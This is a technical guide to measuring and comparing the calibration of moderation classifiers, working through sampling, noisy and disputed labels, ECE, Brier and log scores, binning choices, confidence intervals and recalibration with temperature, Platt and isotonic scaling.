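Any comparison should start with a written definition of the label, including whether a message that quotes a slur in order to complain about it counts as harassment. If the guard's built-in policy differs from the human labellers' definition, the guard will look miscalibrated. A company should count that against the guard, because it will have to deal with the mismatch. A researcher comparing training methods should remove the mismatch by giving the labellers and both models the same written definition, as Rafe and Das did with their human coders and models. The evaluator should then put equal effort into writing each model's prompt, using cases that are not in the final test.

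The test cases should come from the population the system will serve, ideally as a random sample. On a forum where few messages break the rules, a random sample can require labelling thousands of harmless messages to find a few dozen violations. Oversampling messages with high scores reduces the labelling, provided the evaluation weights each sampled message by the number of messages it represents.

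Suppose a forum has 100,000 messages, and 6,000 of them score above 0.3. Moderators label 600 of those (1 in 10) and 470 of the other 94,000 (1 in 200). They find 300 violations in the first sample and 5 in the second, so 305 of the 1,070 labeled messages, or 29%, are violations. Weighting each violation by 10 in the first sample and by 200 in the second gives an estimate of 3,000 + 1,000 = 4,000 violations, or 4% of all messages.

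Sampling should use both models' scores. If it uses only the guard's, some messages that the chat model scores highly will fall into the thinly sampled group. Each of these messages has a weight of 200, so a handful can substantially change the chat model's result.

Test cases may also have been in a model's training data. A model that has memorised the labels of a public benchmark will be confident and correct on it, so it will look better calibrated there than it will be on new messages. The safest test cases are private ones written after both models finished training. Contamination is less of a worry when both models start from the same checkpoint, because they share the same training data up to that point, but near-duplicates of later training examples still need to be removed from the test set.

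### When the reference labels are wrong

Human labels contain mistakes, and these can make a good model look bad. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, give the relation for a labeller who flags a share a of harmless cases and a share b of true violations:

P(flagged | p̂) = a + (b − a) × P(Y = 1 | p̂)

Suppose a labeller flags 5% of messages that follow the rules (a = 0.05) and 85% of messages that break one (b = 0.85). In a group where 80% of messages break a rule, the labeller will flag 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.80 = 69%. A model that correctly gives these messages a probability of 0.80 will appear overconfident by 11 percentage points, while one that gives them 0.69 will appear perfectly calibrated. Labelling more messages makes the 69% more precise but doesn't remove the bias, and a majority vote among several labellers may not remove it either.

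If a and b are known, reversing the relation gives (0.69 − 0.05) / 0.80 = 0.80. Hanada and Futami show how to estimate the two rates from several labellers whose mistakes are independent. Their method also assumes that the rate of mistakes on true violations is the same at every score, and likewise for harmless cases. That is doubtful in moderation, where borderline messages probably cause more mistakes than obvious ones. Having experts carefully relabel a random subset is slower but needs fewer assumptions.

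### When labellers disagree

Annotators sometimes disagree without any of them being mistaken. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) cites work on politeness in which annotators' demographic backgrounds affected their labels, and argues that such disagreement often reflects real differences in perception. When it does, the evaluator has to decide whether the probability should refer to the majority's verdict or to that of one moderator picked at random.

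The choice between majority labels and individual moderators' labels can decide which model scores better. Imagine a type of message that 70% of moderators would remove, and a panel large enough that the majority always votes for removal. One model gives these messages a 0.99 probability of removal and another gives them 0.70. Against the majority label, their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.09, so the first model is better. Against the label of a randomly chosen moderator, the scores are 0.29 and 0.21, so the second is better. Majority labels favour whichever model is closer to certainty on disputed cases. If reinforcement learning pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1, using majority labels could hide part of the harm to calibration.

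Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, show a similar reversal in a simulation with one ambiguous group of cases, split 70 to 30. A standard correction fitted to majority labels cut ECE from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against those labels, but raised it from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against individually drawn labels.

The natural reference is individual labels if each message will go to a single moderator, and the majority label if a panel makes the final decision. In either case, the evaluator should keep every labeller's answer and all disputed messages, since those are where a middling probability may be right.

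A few labels per message give only a rough estimate of how opinion is split. For a set of cyberbullying comments with five labels each, *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) estimates that even a model that predicted the true split exactly would have a Brier score of 0.069 against the observed labels. This sampling error adds the same amount, on average, to both models' scores, so it doesn't bias the difference between them, but neither score should be expected to reach zero.

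### A larger model as the reference

Labels from a larger language model cost little, and they are the right reference if the company wants a cheaper substitute for that model. A classifier calibrated to them estimates how often the larger model would label messages as breaking the rules. This can differ from how often messages actually break them, and the larger model has its own values of a and b.

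The larger model's mistakes are also likely to be correlated with the classifier's. Suppose 100 messages contain a new coded insult that neither model recognises. The classifier labels them all "allowed" with confidence 0.95, and the larger model agrees every time. The classifier then appears slightly underconfident, even though it is wrong on all 100. A classifier trained on the larger model's outputs would benefit most from these shared mistakes, so using the larger model as the reference could favour that classifier over one trained on human labels. Sending only the disagreements to a human would miss all 100 messages, so the human check also needs a random sample of the agreements.

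### Splitting the data and running the models

Before running anything, the evaluator should divide the labelled cases into three sets: one for choosing prompts and checkpoints, one for fitting corrections to the probabilities, and one for the final test. Messages from the same thread or author should go in the same set, because they resemble each other. Yaldiz and colleagues picked their best checkpoints on the test set, which tends to make results look better than they are.

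Both models must then classify the same cases. If the chat model refuses to process the most offensive messages and the evaluator drops them, the chat model gets an easier test than the guard. The evaluator can keep the two sets the same by deciding in advance how to handle refusals, such as counting each one as the base rate or sending it to a human at a fixed cost. When comparing checkpoints of one model, the evaluator can also use the same tokens. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which reran OLMo 2's later training with the developers' original commands, scored the same tokens at the same positions for every model.

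A reasoning model needs several runs on each case. The evaluator should save each run separately, with the unrounded probability of every label, the total probability on valid labels, the full text, and the prompt and sampling settings. An average alone would not show whether the runs agreed.

Companies can change the model behind a product name. The evaluator can save the version identifier returned with each call, and can alternate calls to the two models so that a change in one week doesn't affect only half of the comparison. The evaluator can also run a fixed set of cases at the start and end of the study. If the answers differ by more than they do between runs on the same day, the model has probably changed, and the earlier and later results need separate analysis.

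## Computing the difference in calibration

Several standard calculations compare two models' probabilities on the same test cases, and which model scores better can depend on the calculation. In a hypothetical test, a supervised model, S, and a reinforcement-trained model, R, each label the same 1,000 forum messages as "breaks a rule" or "allowed". Each model uses only two or three confidence values, which keeps the arithmetic short.

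| Model | Confidence | Messages | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.95 | 400 | 0.94 | +0.01 |
| S | 0.80 | 300 | 0.78 | +0.02 |
| S | 0.60 | 300 | 0.63 | −0.03 |
| R | 0.99 | 900 | 0.87 | +0.12 |
| R | 0.70 | 100 | 0.60 | +0.10 |

Overall, S labels 79.9% of the messages correctly and R labels 84.3% correctly.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

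A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, with one point for each group of cases. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's lie below it. S's three points are within 0.03 of the diagonal, while R's two are 0.12 and 0.10 below it.

Each point needs an error bar, because the accuracy of a group is an estimate. Its standard error is √(a(1 − a)/n) for accuracy a and n cases. For S's messages at 0.60, the standard error is 0.028, so the gap of 0.03 could easily be chance. For R's messages at 0.99, it is 0.011, so the gap of 0.12 is very unlikely to be chance. The diagram also needs a histogram of the confidences beside it. Yaldiz and colleagues recommend reading the two together, since confidences that cluster around one value do little to show which answers to doubt. This applies to R, which gives 90% of its messages the same confidence.

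Most models return many different values, so the evaluator has to sort them into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9. Lane advises plotting each point at the bin's mean confidence, because the midpoint is misleading when most of the cases are near one end of the bin.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of cases. With n_k of the N cases in group k, mean confidence c_k and accuracy a_k:

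ECE = Σ (n_k/N) × |c_k − a_k|

The expected calibration error is 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.03 = 0.019 for S and 0.9 × 0.12 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.118 for R. Silva Filho and colleagues prefer to call it "estimated" calibration error because it comes from a finite sample.

ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so it helps to report mean confidence too. R's mean confidence is 0.961, which exceeds its accuracy by 0.118, so its whole ECE comes from overconfidence. S's mean confidence is 0.800, almost exactly its accuracy, because its overconfidence in some bins cancels its underconfidence in others.

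*Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) points out that a model can reach a low ECE without changing any of its labels, by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every label. If R reported 0.843 for every message, its ECE would fall to zero and its accuracy would not change, but a moderator could no longer tell which labels were doubtful. A table with only accuracy and ECE would show the improvement but not this loss.

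Lane points out that ECE computed on the probability of a rare label can also be small when that probability is wrong by a large factor. If a model gives every message a 0.001 probability of containing a threat and 1% of them do, the probability is too low by a factor of ten, but ECE is only 0.009.

### Why R has the better Brier score

We compute the Brier score from confidences by coding the outcome as 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. With two labels, this gives the same result as using the probability of "breaks a rule", because switching labels changes p to 1 − p and y to 1 − y, which leaves the squared difference unchanged. R has a better Brier score than S (0.140 versus 0.144), even though its ECE is six times as high.

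The Brier score splits into two parts:

Brier = Σ (n_k/N)(c_k − a_k)² + Σ (n_k/N) a_k(1 − a_k)

The first part is the calibration term, which is zero when confidence matches accuracy in every group. The second is the score the model would get if each confidence were replaced with the accuracy of its group. The calibration term is 0.0004 for S and 0.0140 for R, and the second part is 0.144 for S and 0.126 for R. Miscalibration accounts for about a tenth of R's score, but R's second part is lower than S's by more than that amount.

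Splitting the second part again shows where this lead comes from. It equals a(1 − a), where a is the model's overall accuracy, minus a "resolution" term that measures how far the groups' accuracies spread around a:

| Part of the Brier score | S | R |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration term | 0.0004 | 0.0140 |
| a(1 − a) | 0.1606 | 0.1324 |
| Resolution (subtracted) | 0.0166 | 0.0066 |
| Brier score | 0.1444 | 0.1398 |

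R leads only because it is right more often. S is better calibrated and better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones (AUC 0.72, compared with 0.59 for R).

The split is exact here because all the cases in a group share one confidence value. If every case had its own value, each group would hold a single case with an accuracy of 0 or 1, and the calibration term would equal the whole score. Models with continuous outputs therefore need bins or a fitted curve to separate the two parts, and the result depends on that choice.

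### The log score and probabilities of zero

The log score reverses the ranking, with 0.448 for S and 0.616 for R. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) cites earlier evidence that proper scoring rules can rank the same models differently. Here they do so because R made 117 mistakes at a probability of 0.99, each of which adds 0.98 to the Brier total but 4.61 to the log total. With the calibration term removed, R leads on the log score too, by 0.415 to 0.447, so the two rules differ only in how heavily they penalize R's overconfidence.

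If R had returned 1.00 for those 900 messages, it would have given the true label a probability of zero 117 times, and its log score would have been infinite. An interface that rounds to two decimal places can cause this by turning 0.996 into 1.00. Evaluators usually avoid the infinity by setting a minimum probability, but then the minimum largely determines the score. Each of the 117 mistakes adds 6.9 to the total if the minimum is one in a thousand, and 13.8 if it is one in a million. Using unrounded probabilities is a better fix. If they aren't available, the evaluator should publish the minimum and the number of cases it affected.

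Lane notes that even a small but nonzero probability for the labelled class can produce a very large log loss, so a few mislabelled cases can dominate the average. The Brier score is the safer main measure when the human labels may be unreliable.

### When higher accuracy lowers ECE

A model that reports a confidence of 1 for every answer has an ECE equal to its error rate. If training raises its accuracy from 70% to 80%, its ECE falls from 0.30 to 0.20, although its confidence is still 1 for every answer. More generally, a model with constant confidence q and accuracy a has an ECE of |a − q|.

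The lower ECE benefits users because the confidences are now closer to the model's actual accuracy, but it does not show that training taught the model to judge its own uncertainty. Yaldiz and colleagues make this point about their GRPO models. On one commonsense test, their smallest model's accuracy rose by 6.2 percentage points and its ECE fell by 5.5, so nearly all of its answers must still have had confidence close to 1.

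Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, found the same pattern between models. Across 40 comparisons of model pairs, differences in accuracy and differences in ECE correlated at −0.67. They propose several ways to hold accuracy fixed. One keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, which retained a median of 78% of them. Another gives extra weight to the more accurate model's mistakes until its accuracy matches the other model's. These controls often changed which model was better calibrated.

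In the example, the reweighting raises R's ECE from 0.118 to 0.160 and its Brier score from 0.140 to 0.177, so R loses its lead over S. This supports the view that the lead came from accuracy. But the adjusted ECE no longer measures calibration, because the adjustment selects cases by their outcome. The same reweighting would raise the ECE of a perfectly calibrated model that gave every answer a probability of 0.843 from zero to 0.044.

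Keeping only the questions that both models get right or both get wrong has a similar flaw. Suppose two models are perfectly calibrated at 0.80 and make independent mistakes. Both are right on 64% of the questions and both are wrong on 4%, so their accuracy on the remaining questions is 94% and each looks underconfident by 14 points. The adjusted figures are useful for comparing the models' confidence when both are wrong, but they shouldn't replace the unadjusted ones.

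Yang and colleagues also have both models judge the same candidate answers. In classification the candidates are the labels, so the evaluator compares the two models' probabilities for "breaks a rule" on every message. Both models then have the same base rate, and the evaluator can see errors on the two labels that cancel when confidences are pooled. Accuracy still affects the comparison, because a model that returns only 0 or 1 has an ECE equal to its error rate.

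### Small samples make good models look worse

ECE is almost never zero in a finite sample, even for a perfectly calibrated model. If ten cases each have a true probability of 0.8, the number of right answers will often be seven or nine instead of eight, and ECE counts every such deviation as an error. For n cases with true probability p, the expected gap is roughly

√(2p(1 − p)/(πn))

If a calibrated model predicts a probability of 0.8 for every case in a bin, the observed frequency will differ from 0.8 by an average of about 0.10 with ten cases in the bin and 0.03 with a hundred. Using more bins on the same data therefore tends to raise the model's ECE.

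By this formula, a perfectly calibrated model with S's confidences would have an expected ECE of about 0.016 on 1,000 messages, so S's ECE of 0.019 is only slightly above what chance alone would produce. For a perfectly calibrated model with R's confidences, the expected ECE is 0.006, far below R's 0.118.

The bias doesn't cancel when we subtract one ECE from the other. *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (2022) shows in simulations that the bias is larger for better calibrated models. Chance deviations always add to the measured error of a perfectly calibrated model, but when a model's accuracy is well below its confidence, they are as likely to shrink the gap as to widen it. A small test set therefore tends to understate the advantage of the better calibrated model.

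Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated test sets with known calibration errors to find how much data an evaluator needs. They needed more than 10,000 cases to detect an error of 2%, and with fewer than 500 cases they could reliably detect only errors above 10%. Many published comparisons of language models use test sets of a few hundred to a few thousand cases, so small differences in ECE between the models deserve little weight.

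### Choosing the bins

Equal-width bins divide the scale into intervals of the same size, such as ten steps of 0.1, while equal-count bins each hold the same number of cases. Language models often give most answers a confidence near 1, which leaves the lower equal-width bins nearly empty and makes their accuracies very noisy. Roelofs and colleagues found less bias with equal-count bins on all three of their image datasets, although equal-width bins were the common choice.

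Equal-count bins fail when many cases share one probability. R gives 900 messages a probability of 0.99, for example, so there is no basis for dividing them between bins. The natural approach is then to group cases that have the same probability. Rafe and Das did this for Jev, which returns at most 100 different probabilities. The method also suits verbalised probabilities, provided each value has enough cases.

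Too few bins can hide miscalibration. If we put all of S's messages into one bin, its ECE drops from 0.019 to 0.001, because its overconfidence at 0.95 and 0.80 offsets its underconfidence at 0.60. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that, with unlimited data, binning can only lower the measured error. They also tested an image classifier whose probabilities they had corrected. Its calibration error appeared to be about 0.02 with 15 bins but was at least twice that with finer bins.

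The best number of bins grows with the size of the test set. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derive the number that minimises their bound on the bias. Roelofs and colleagues instead increase the number of equal-count bins as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. This assumes that more confident answers are at least as accurate, which is usually reasonable but worth checking in a model whose training has distorted its confidence.

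The number of bins matters much less when the error is large. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) recomputed the ECE of a Llama-3 model on non-English questions with 10 to 25 bins, and the ECE stayed between 22.8% and 23.3%. R's error of 0.118 wouldn't change much either, because R is overconfident at both of its values. An evaluator can repeat the calculation with 10, 15 and 20 bins and distrust any ranking that changes.

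### Estimators that reduce the bias

Meteorologists developed a correction that subtracts the error expected by chance from each group's squared gap. Kumar and colleagues give it as:

Σ (n_k/N) × [(c_k − a_k)² − a_k(1 − a_k)/(n_k − 1)]

Correcting for bias changes the estimated calibration term of the Brier score from 0.0140 to 0.0136 for R, and from 0.0004 to −0.00003 for S. The corrected value for S is effectively zero, so the test gives no evidence that S is miscalibrated. A slightly negative estimate is normal for a well-calibrated model, and setting negative values to zero before averaging over datasets brings back some of the bias.

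Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, measure calibration without bins. They sort the cases by probability, subtract each probability from its outcome, multiply each result by the next one, and average the products. Neighbouring cases have nearly the same probability, and if the model is calibrated, their chance deviations are independent, so the products average to about zero. Among R's messages at 0.99, the outcome is 0.12 below the probability on average, so the products average 0.12² = 0.0144, the squared gap for that group. Tied values like R's need a small extension of the method. The expected result never exceeds the true squared error, but it can be well below it if the model's error changes sharply between neighbouring probabilities.

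Chatterjee and Barber adapt a proof that, for a model with continuous outputs, any estimator of the squared calibration error will be badly wrong for some population, however large the sample. In practice, evaluators therefore assume that accuracy changes fairly smoothly with confidence.

*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) treats measuring calibration as a prediction problem. The method fits a correction to the probabilities on part of the test data, then uses the remaining cases to check whether the correction moves each probability in the right direction. A poor correction can only lower the expected estimate, so the method doesn't count noise as miscalibration. It can also measure overconfidence and underconfidence separately.

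A comparison of V-ECE with 16 other methods on 176 two-label classifiers used simulated outcomes, so the true error was known. Most methods that fit and measure on the same cases overestimated the absolute error in 69% to 98% of trials, while versions of V-ECE did so in 13% to 34%. However, ordinary ECE with 15 equal-count bins was statistically tied with the default V-ECE in how accurately it estimated the error. Methods that reuse the same cases were also better at ranking the eight models on each dataset by absolute error. The classifiers were for tabular data, and many were already well calibrated, so the results may not carry over to very overconfident language models. Still, they suggest that equal-count ECE is good enough for ranking two models, while a corrected estimate is better for judging how large the error is.

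### Calibration slope and intercept

A reliability diagram can also be summarised by fitting a curve. Rafe and Das describe the standard method from medical statistics, a logistic regression of the outcome on the log odds of the stated probability. For confidence c:

P(correct) = σ(α + β × log(c/(1 − c)))

Here σ converts log odds back into a probability. A calibrated model has an intercept α of 0 and a slope β of 1. A slope below 1 means the probabilities are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are not extreme enough.

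R has a slope of 0.40 and an intercept of 0.07. S has a slope of 0.86 and an intercept of 0.15, but the standard error of its slope is about 0.09, so the data are consistent with a slope of 1. Reinforcement learning that pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1 should lower the slope. The slope is therefore a more specific test of that effect than ECE. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's logits by a single number, corrects probabilities that are too close to 0 and 1.

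Fitting the curve to the probability of "breaks a rule" is also useful, because the intercept then shows whether the model is biased towards one label. In the threats example, where the model returned 0.001 and the true rate was 0.01, the error was nearly invisible in ECE but is obvious from the intercept, which would be 2.3 with the slope held at 1.

A straight line in log odds can miss a more complicated pattern, so the slope can't replace the diagram. The fit also becomes unreliable when the scores separate the two outcomes almost perfectly. Probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 need a small adjustment because their log odds are infinite.

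### Paired intervals and sample size

Both models classified the same messages, so we should compare them message by message. For each one, subtract R's squared error from S's. The mean of these differences is the difference in Brier score, and its 95% interval is roughly

mean difference ± 1.96 × SD/√N

where SD is the standard deviation of the differences. Pairing helps because some messages are hard for both models, and subtracting removes the variation that they share.

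Suppose the measured difference between two checkpoints is 0.005, and the per-case differences have a standard deviation of 0.15. The 95% interval excludes zero when N is greater than (1.96 × 0.15/0.005)², or about 3,500 cases. But if the true difference is 0.005, the measured difference will fall below that about half the time, and with 3,500 cases the interval will then include zero. An 80% chance of excluding zero requires about 7,100 cases.

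The standard deviation for S and R depends on how much their errors overlap. It is about 0.39 if the errors are unrelated, and at least 0.16 however much they overlap. With 1,000 messages, the interval therefore extends at least 0.010 on either side of R's lead of 0.005, so the test can't establish which model has the better Brier score. It does clearly show that R is more overconfident.

ECE is not an average of separate scores for each case, so its interval requires a bootstrap:

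1. Draw 1,000 messages at random with replacement from the test set, keeping both models' outputs for each message together.
2. Recompute ECE for both models, and take the difference.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times. The range that holds the middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

The same draws can provide intervals for the slope, the AUC and accuracy. Resampling adds noise, which raises ECE, so Rafe and Das shifted each interval back by the average amount that resampling added. They also resampled whole crash reports, because one report could supply up to 16 judgements. The equivalent for a forum is to resample whole threads, or all of an author's messages, and to keep all of a reasoning model's runs on a message together.

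An oversampled test set has an effective sample size smaller than its actual size. After weighting, the 2,416 human judgements in Rafe and Das's study gave about as much information as 1,265 from a simple random sample. An evaluator who oversamples likely violations should therefore use the effective sample size when calculating how many judgements are needed.

These intervals treat the two trained models as fixed, so they leave out the variation between training runs. Any claim about reinforcement learning in general has to account for that variation, and adding more messages can't make up for having only one run of each method. With five runs of each, the evaluator should compute a score for each run and compare the two sets of five.

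### Which figures to report together

A comparison should give accuracy, a measure of discrimination, ECE with its binning method, the calibration slope and intercept, and at least one proper score with its calibration term shown separately. For S and R, the main figures are:

| Measure | S | R |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.799 | 0.843 |
| Mean confidence | 0.800 | 0.961 |
| AUC, right answers against wrong ones | 0.72 | 0.59 |
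| ECE, grouped by exact value | 0.019 | 0.118 |
| Expected ECE if perfectly calibrated | 0.016 | 0.006 |
| Calibration slope | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| Calibration intercept | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Brier score | 0.144 | 0.140 |
| Brier score without the calibration term | 0.144 | 0.126 |
| Log score | 0.448 | 0.616 |

The reliability diagrams and histograms should accompany the table, along with the number of cases and paired intervals for the differences.

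A company that knows its costs should also calculate the expected cost of using each model. If a perfect review costs a tenth as much as an undetected error, as in the earlier example, any label with a confidence below 0.90 goes to review. S sends 600 messages to review and makes 24 errors on the rest, which together cost as much as 84 undetected errors. R sends 100 to review and makes 117 errors on the other 900, for a cost of 127. Correcting R's probabilities would send every message to review and reduce its cost to 100, still more than S's. S is therefore the better choice for this company, even though R is more accurate and has the lower Brier score.

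## Recalibrating both models and comparing again

R's probabilities were far too high, but a user with some labelled messages could correct them before acting on them. This correction, called recalibration, involves fitting a function on labelled cases after training and using it to turn a model's scores into better probabilities. Because users can do this, an evaluator has reason to compare the two models twice. The raw comparison measures the quality of the probabilities each model delivers, which matters to anyone who will use them uncorrected. The second comparison, made after recalibrating both models with the same method, measures how much usable information their scores hold.

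The second comparison also helps to diagnose what reinforcement learning did. If training multiplied every logit by about the same number, dividing by that number undoes the change, but no later correction can separate right and wrong answers that training gave the same score.

### Three standard corrections

Temperature scaling divides the logit of every label by one number, T, before the softmax:

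P(y | x) = exp(z(y)/T) / Σ exp(z(y′)/T), summing over the valid labels y′

As with the sampling temperature, a T above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together. The labels keep their order, so the chosen label never changes. The evaluator picks the T that gives the best average log score on labelled calibration cases. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives the same result as dividing the logits by T, so the method also works when an interface returns probabilities but no logits.

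This T changes only the final label probabilities. It is separate from the sampling temperature, and raising the sampling temperature of a reasoning model would also change the traces it writes.

With two labels, temperature scaling divides the log odds by T. Platt scaling multiplies them by a slope and adds an intercept:

p_new = σ(a × log(p/(1 − p)) + b)

The logistic regression that gave the calibration slope and intercept earlier can also correct the probabilities. When p is the probability of a named label, such as "breaks a rule", the intercept can remove a bias towards that label. It can also change which label is most probable, so accuracy may rise or fall.

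Isotonic regression assumes no particular formula. It finds the non-decreasing function g that minimises

Σ (g(pᵢ) − yᵢ)²

The algorithm sorts the cases from lowest score to highest. Wherever a score has a lower rate of positives than the score before it, the algorithm merges the two and gives both their average rate. Suppose six sorted messages have outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. The second and third are out of order, so the algorithm replaces both with their average, and the corrected probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 1.

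### Correcting R and S

For R, the best temperature is about 2.4. A confidence of 0.99 has log odds of 4.60, and dividing by 2.4 gives 1.91, which corresponds to a probability of 0.87. A confidence of 0.70 likewise becomes 0.59. R's actual accuracies at those two confidence values were 0.87 and 0.60, so this single temperature corrects nearly all of its miscalibration. For S, the best temperature is only 1.06.

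| Measure | S, raw | S, T = 1.06 | R, raw | R, T = 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.019 | 0.013 | 0.118 | 0.003 |
| Brier score | 0.144 | 0.144 | 0.140 | 0.126 |
| Log score | 0.448 | 0.447 | 0.616 | 0.415 |
| AUC, right answers against wrong ones | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

The log score favoured S before the correction and favours R after it, while the AUC still favours S. (These figures fit and test each temperature on the same 1,000 messages, only to keep the example short.)

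ECE is a poor basis for the second comparison, because recalibration can bring it close to zero for almost any confidence score. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) compared several such scores for a model that interprets another model's internal activations. When the calibration and test cases came from a random split, all four corrections brought ECE near zero for almost every score, including the least informative ones, and only AUC still distinguished the scores. The second comparison should therefore use proper scoring rules and measures of discrimination such as AUC.

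Counts of confident mistakes have the same weakness. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports the share of all cases that each of several guard models gets wrong with confidence above 90%. That is a sensible measure for a model used without recalibration. Before temperature scaling, R's share is 11.7% and S's is 2.4%. After scaling, none of R's confidences are above 90%, so its share falls to zero even though it makes the same mistakes.

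### How much labelled data each method needs

Temperature scaling fits only one number, so it rarely overfits. With 200 calibration messages from R's population, the value that replaces 0.99 would typically be within about 0.025 of the correct one. Very small calibration sets are riskier. Mattei and Loureiro prove that if the model makes no mistakes on the calibration cases, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which turns every probability into 0 or 1. R is right 84.3% of the time, so it would make no mistakes on a random set of five messages 43% of the time. Requiring T to be at least 1 prevents the correction from making the model more confident.

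He and colleagues tried this with five labelled cases per task on Llama-2-Chat 70B, a model trained with RLHF. Temperature scaling failed to calibrate it on every task, and on some tasks it did worse than no correction. A fixed temperature of 2.5 for every task was a strong baseline, although the best value varied widely between tasks. Their method chose the temperature that best matched the chat model's probabilities to those of its pretrained version. It was the only method that improved calibration on every task, but it requires the pretrained version to be well calibrated.

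Platt scaling needs somewhat more data. *Jev can't be calibrated* (Molas, 2026) suggests that a few hundred labelled examples can be enough. The main risk is that the scores may perfectly separate the outcomes in a small set, which makes the best slope infinite. John Platt's original method reduces this risk by replacing the labels 1 and 0 with less extreme targets, which would be 0.955 and 0.005 for a set of 20 violations and 180 harmless messages.

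The intercept in Platt scaling can matter a lot. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, recalibrated the stated confidence of eleven small models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, with 200 calibration questions for each. Gemma 3 1B answered only about a quarter of the science questions correctly, but its stated confidence was high throughout. Temperature scaling reduced its ECE from 0.687 to 0.262, and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030. Temperature scaling divides the log odds by a positive number, which can't change their sign, so it can't move a stated confidence from above 0.5 to below it. This limit applies because the model gave only one confidence number per answer. With token probabilities for all four options, a high enough temperature could bring the top one down to nearly 0.25.

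Recalibrating a model that needs no correction can also add noise. In Shen's data, Qwen2.5-14B's ECE on the science questions rose from 0.023 to 0.033 after either temperature or Platt scaling.

Isotonic regression can fit almost any rising curve, so it overfits most easily. In the six-message example, it gave the lowest score a probability of exactly 0 based on one message. A common rule of thumb is to use it only with about a thousand cases or more. For the stated confidence of Llama-3.2-3B on one set of exam questions, *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.176 before recalibration, 0.021 after temperature scaling, 0.026 after Platt scaling and 0.078 after isotonic regression. Histogram binning, which replaces each score with the accuracy of its bin, raised the ECE to 0.232.

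Isotonic regression and Platt scaling gave similar ECEs in Shen's study, even with 200 cases. But isotonic regression merged an average of 20 distinct confidence values into about five, which leaves fewer thresholds to choose from.

### Recalibrating models trained with reinforcement learning

Yaldiz and colleagues recalibrated their GRPO models on part of OpenAI's moderation data. The table shows the ECE, in per cent, of these models and the uncorrected SFT models on the rest of that data.

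| Model | GRPO, raw | GRPO, Platt | GRPO, isotonic | SFT, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 12.2 | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 11.0 | 7.8 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.7 | 10.7 | 4.1 | 3.9 |

Isotonic regression brought the GRPO models to about the level of the raw SFT models, so most of the gap in ECE was reversible on messages of the same kind. The study did not recalibrate the SFT models, however, so it has only the GRPO results for the second comparison. The unchanged 10.7 for Platt scaling is odd, because even a crude fit should bring average confidence close to average accuracy. The fitting procedure probably failed for that model.

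The same corrections worked less reliably on XSTest, a different set of prompts. Isotonic regression cut the largest model's ECE there from 13.5% to 1.6%, but the mid-sized model's only from 12.2% to 11.0%.

Stated confidence can need a much stronger correction. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLVR and tested it on medical exam questions. The best temperature was about 47.9, which compressed stated values between 0.5 and 1.0 into the range from 0.50 to 0.62. The correction kept the answers in the same order of confidence, so it did not help choose which ones to refer to a doctor.

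The temperature of 47.9 makes the problem look worse than it is, though. A stated 1.0 has infinite log odds, so no temperature can lower it unless the software first replaces it with a slightly smaller number. The ceiling of 0.62 implies a replacement about one ten-billionth below 1. If the software had used 0.999, a temperature of about 14 would have produced the same 0.62. Anyone comparing temperatures between models should fix this replacement value in advance.

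### What a correction cannot repair

Suppose R had returned 1.00, with no further digits, for the 900 messages it scored at 0.99. Isotonic regression could replace the 1.00 with 0.87, which matches R's accuracy on those messages. But the 783 right answers and 117 wrong ones would still share one score, so no function of that score could separate them. Unrounded logits might separate them, unless the model gives all these messages the same logits. In that case, only another source of information, such as a second model, could help.

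Temperature scaling cannot correct a probability of exactly 0 for the true label, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero, so the log score stays infinite at every temperature. Isotonic regression can replace the zero with a positive rate, but only if the calibration set contains a true case that was scored 0.

A single correction also can't fix errors that differ between groups with equal scores. If 90% of the English messages scored at 0.80 break a rule but only 70% of an equal number of Spanish ones do, the errors cancel overall, so the correction leaves the score at 0.80, which is off by 10 points in each language. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) lists among the limits of temperature scaling that one T cannot fix errors that depend on the domain or the class. Fitting a separate correction for each language would work here if the evaluator knows each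 message's language and has enough labels in both.

A correction may also stop working when the population changes. In Shen's study, the best temperature for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on science questions and 8.94 on questions written to attract common misconceptions. A correction fitted on the science questions would have left the model severely overconfident on the others. Random splits hide this problem because they put similar cases in both the fitting and test sets. An evaluator can estimate how well a correction will last by fitting it on older messages and testing it on newer ones.

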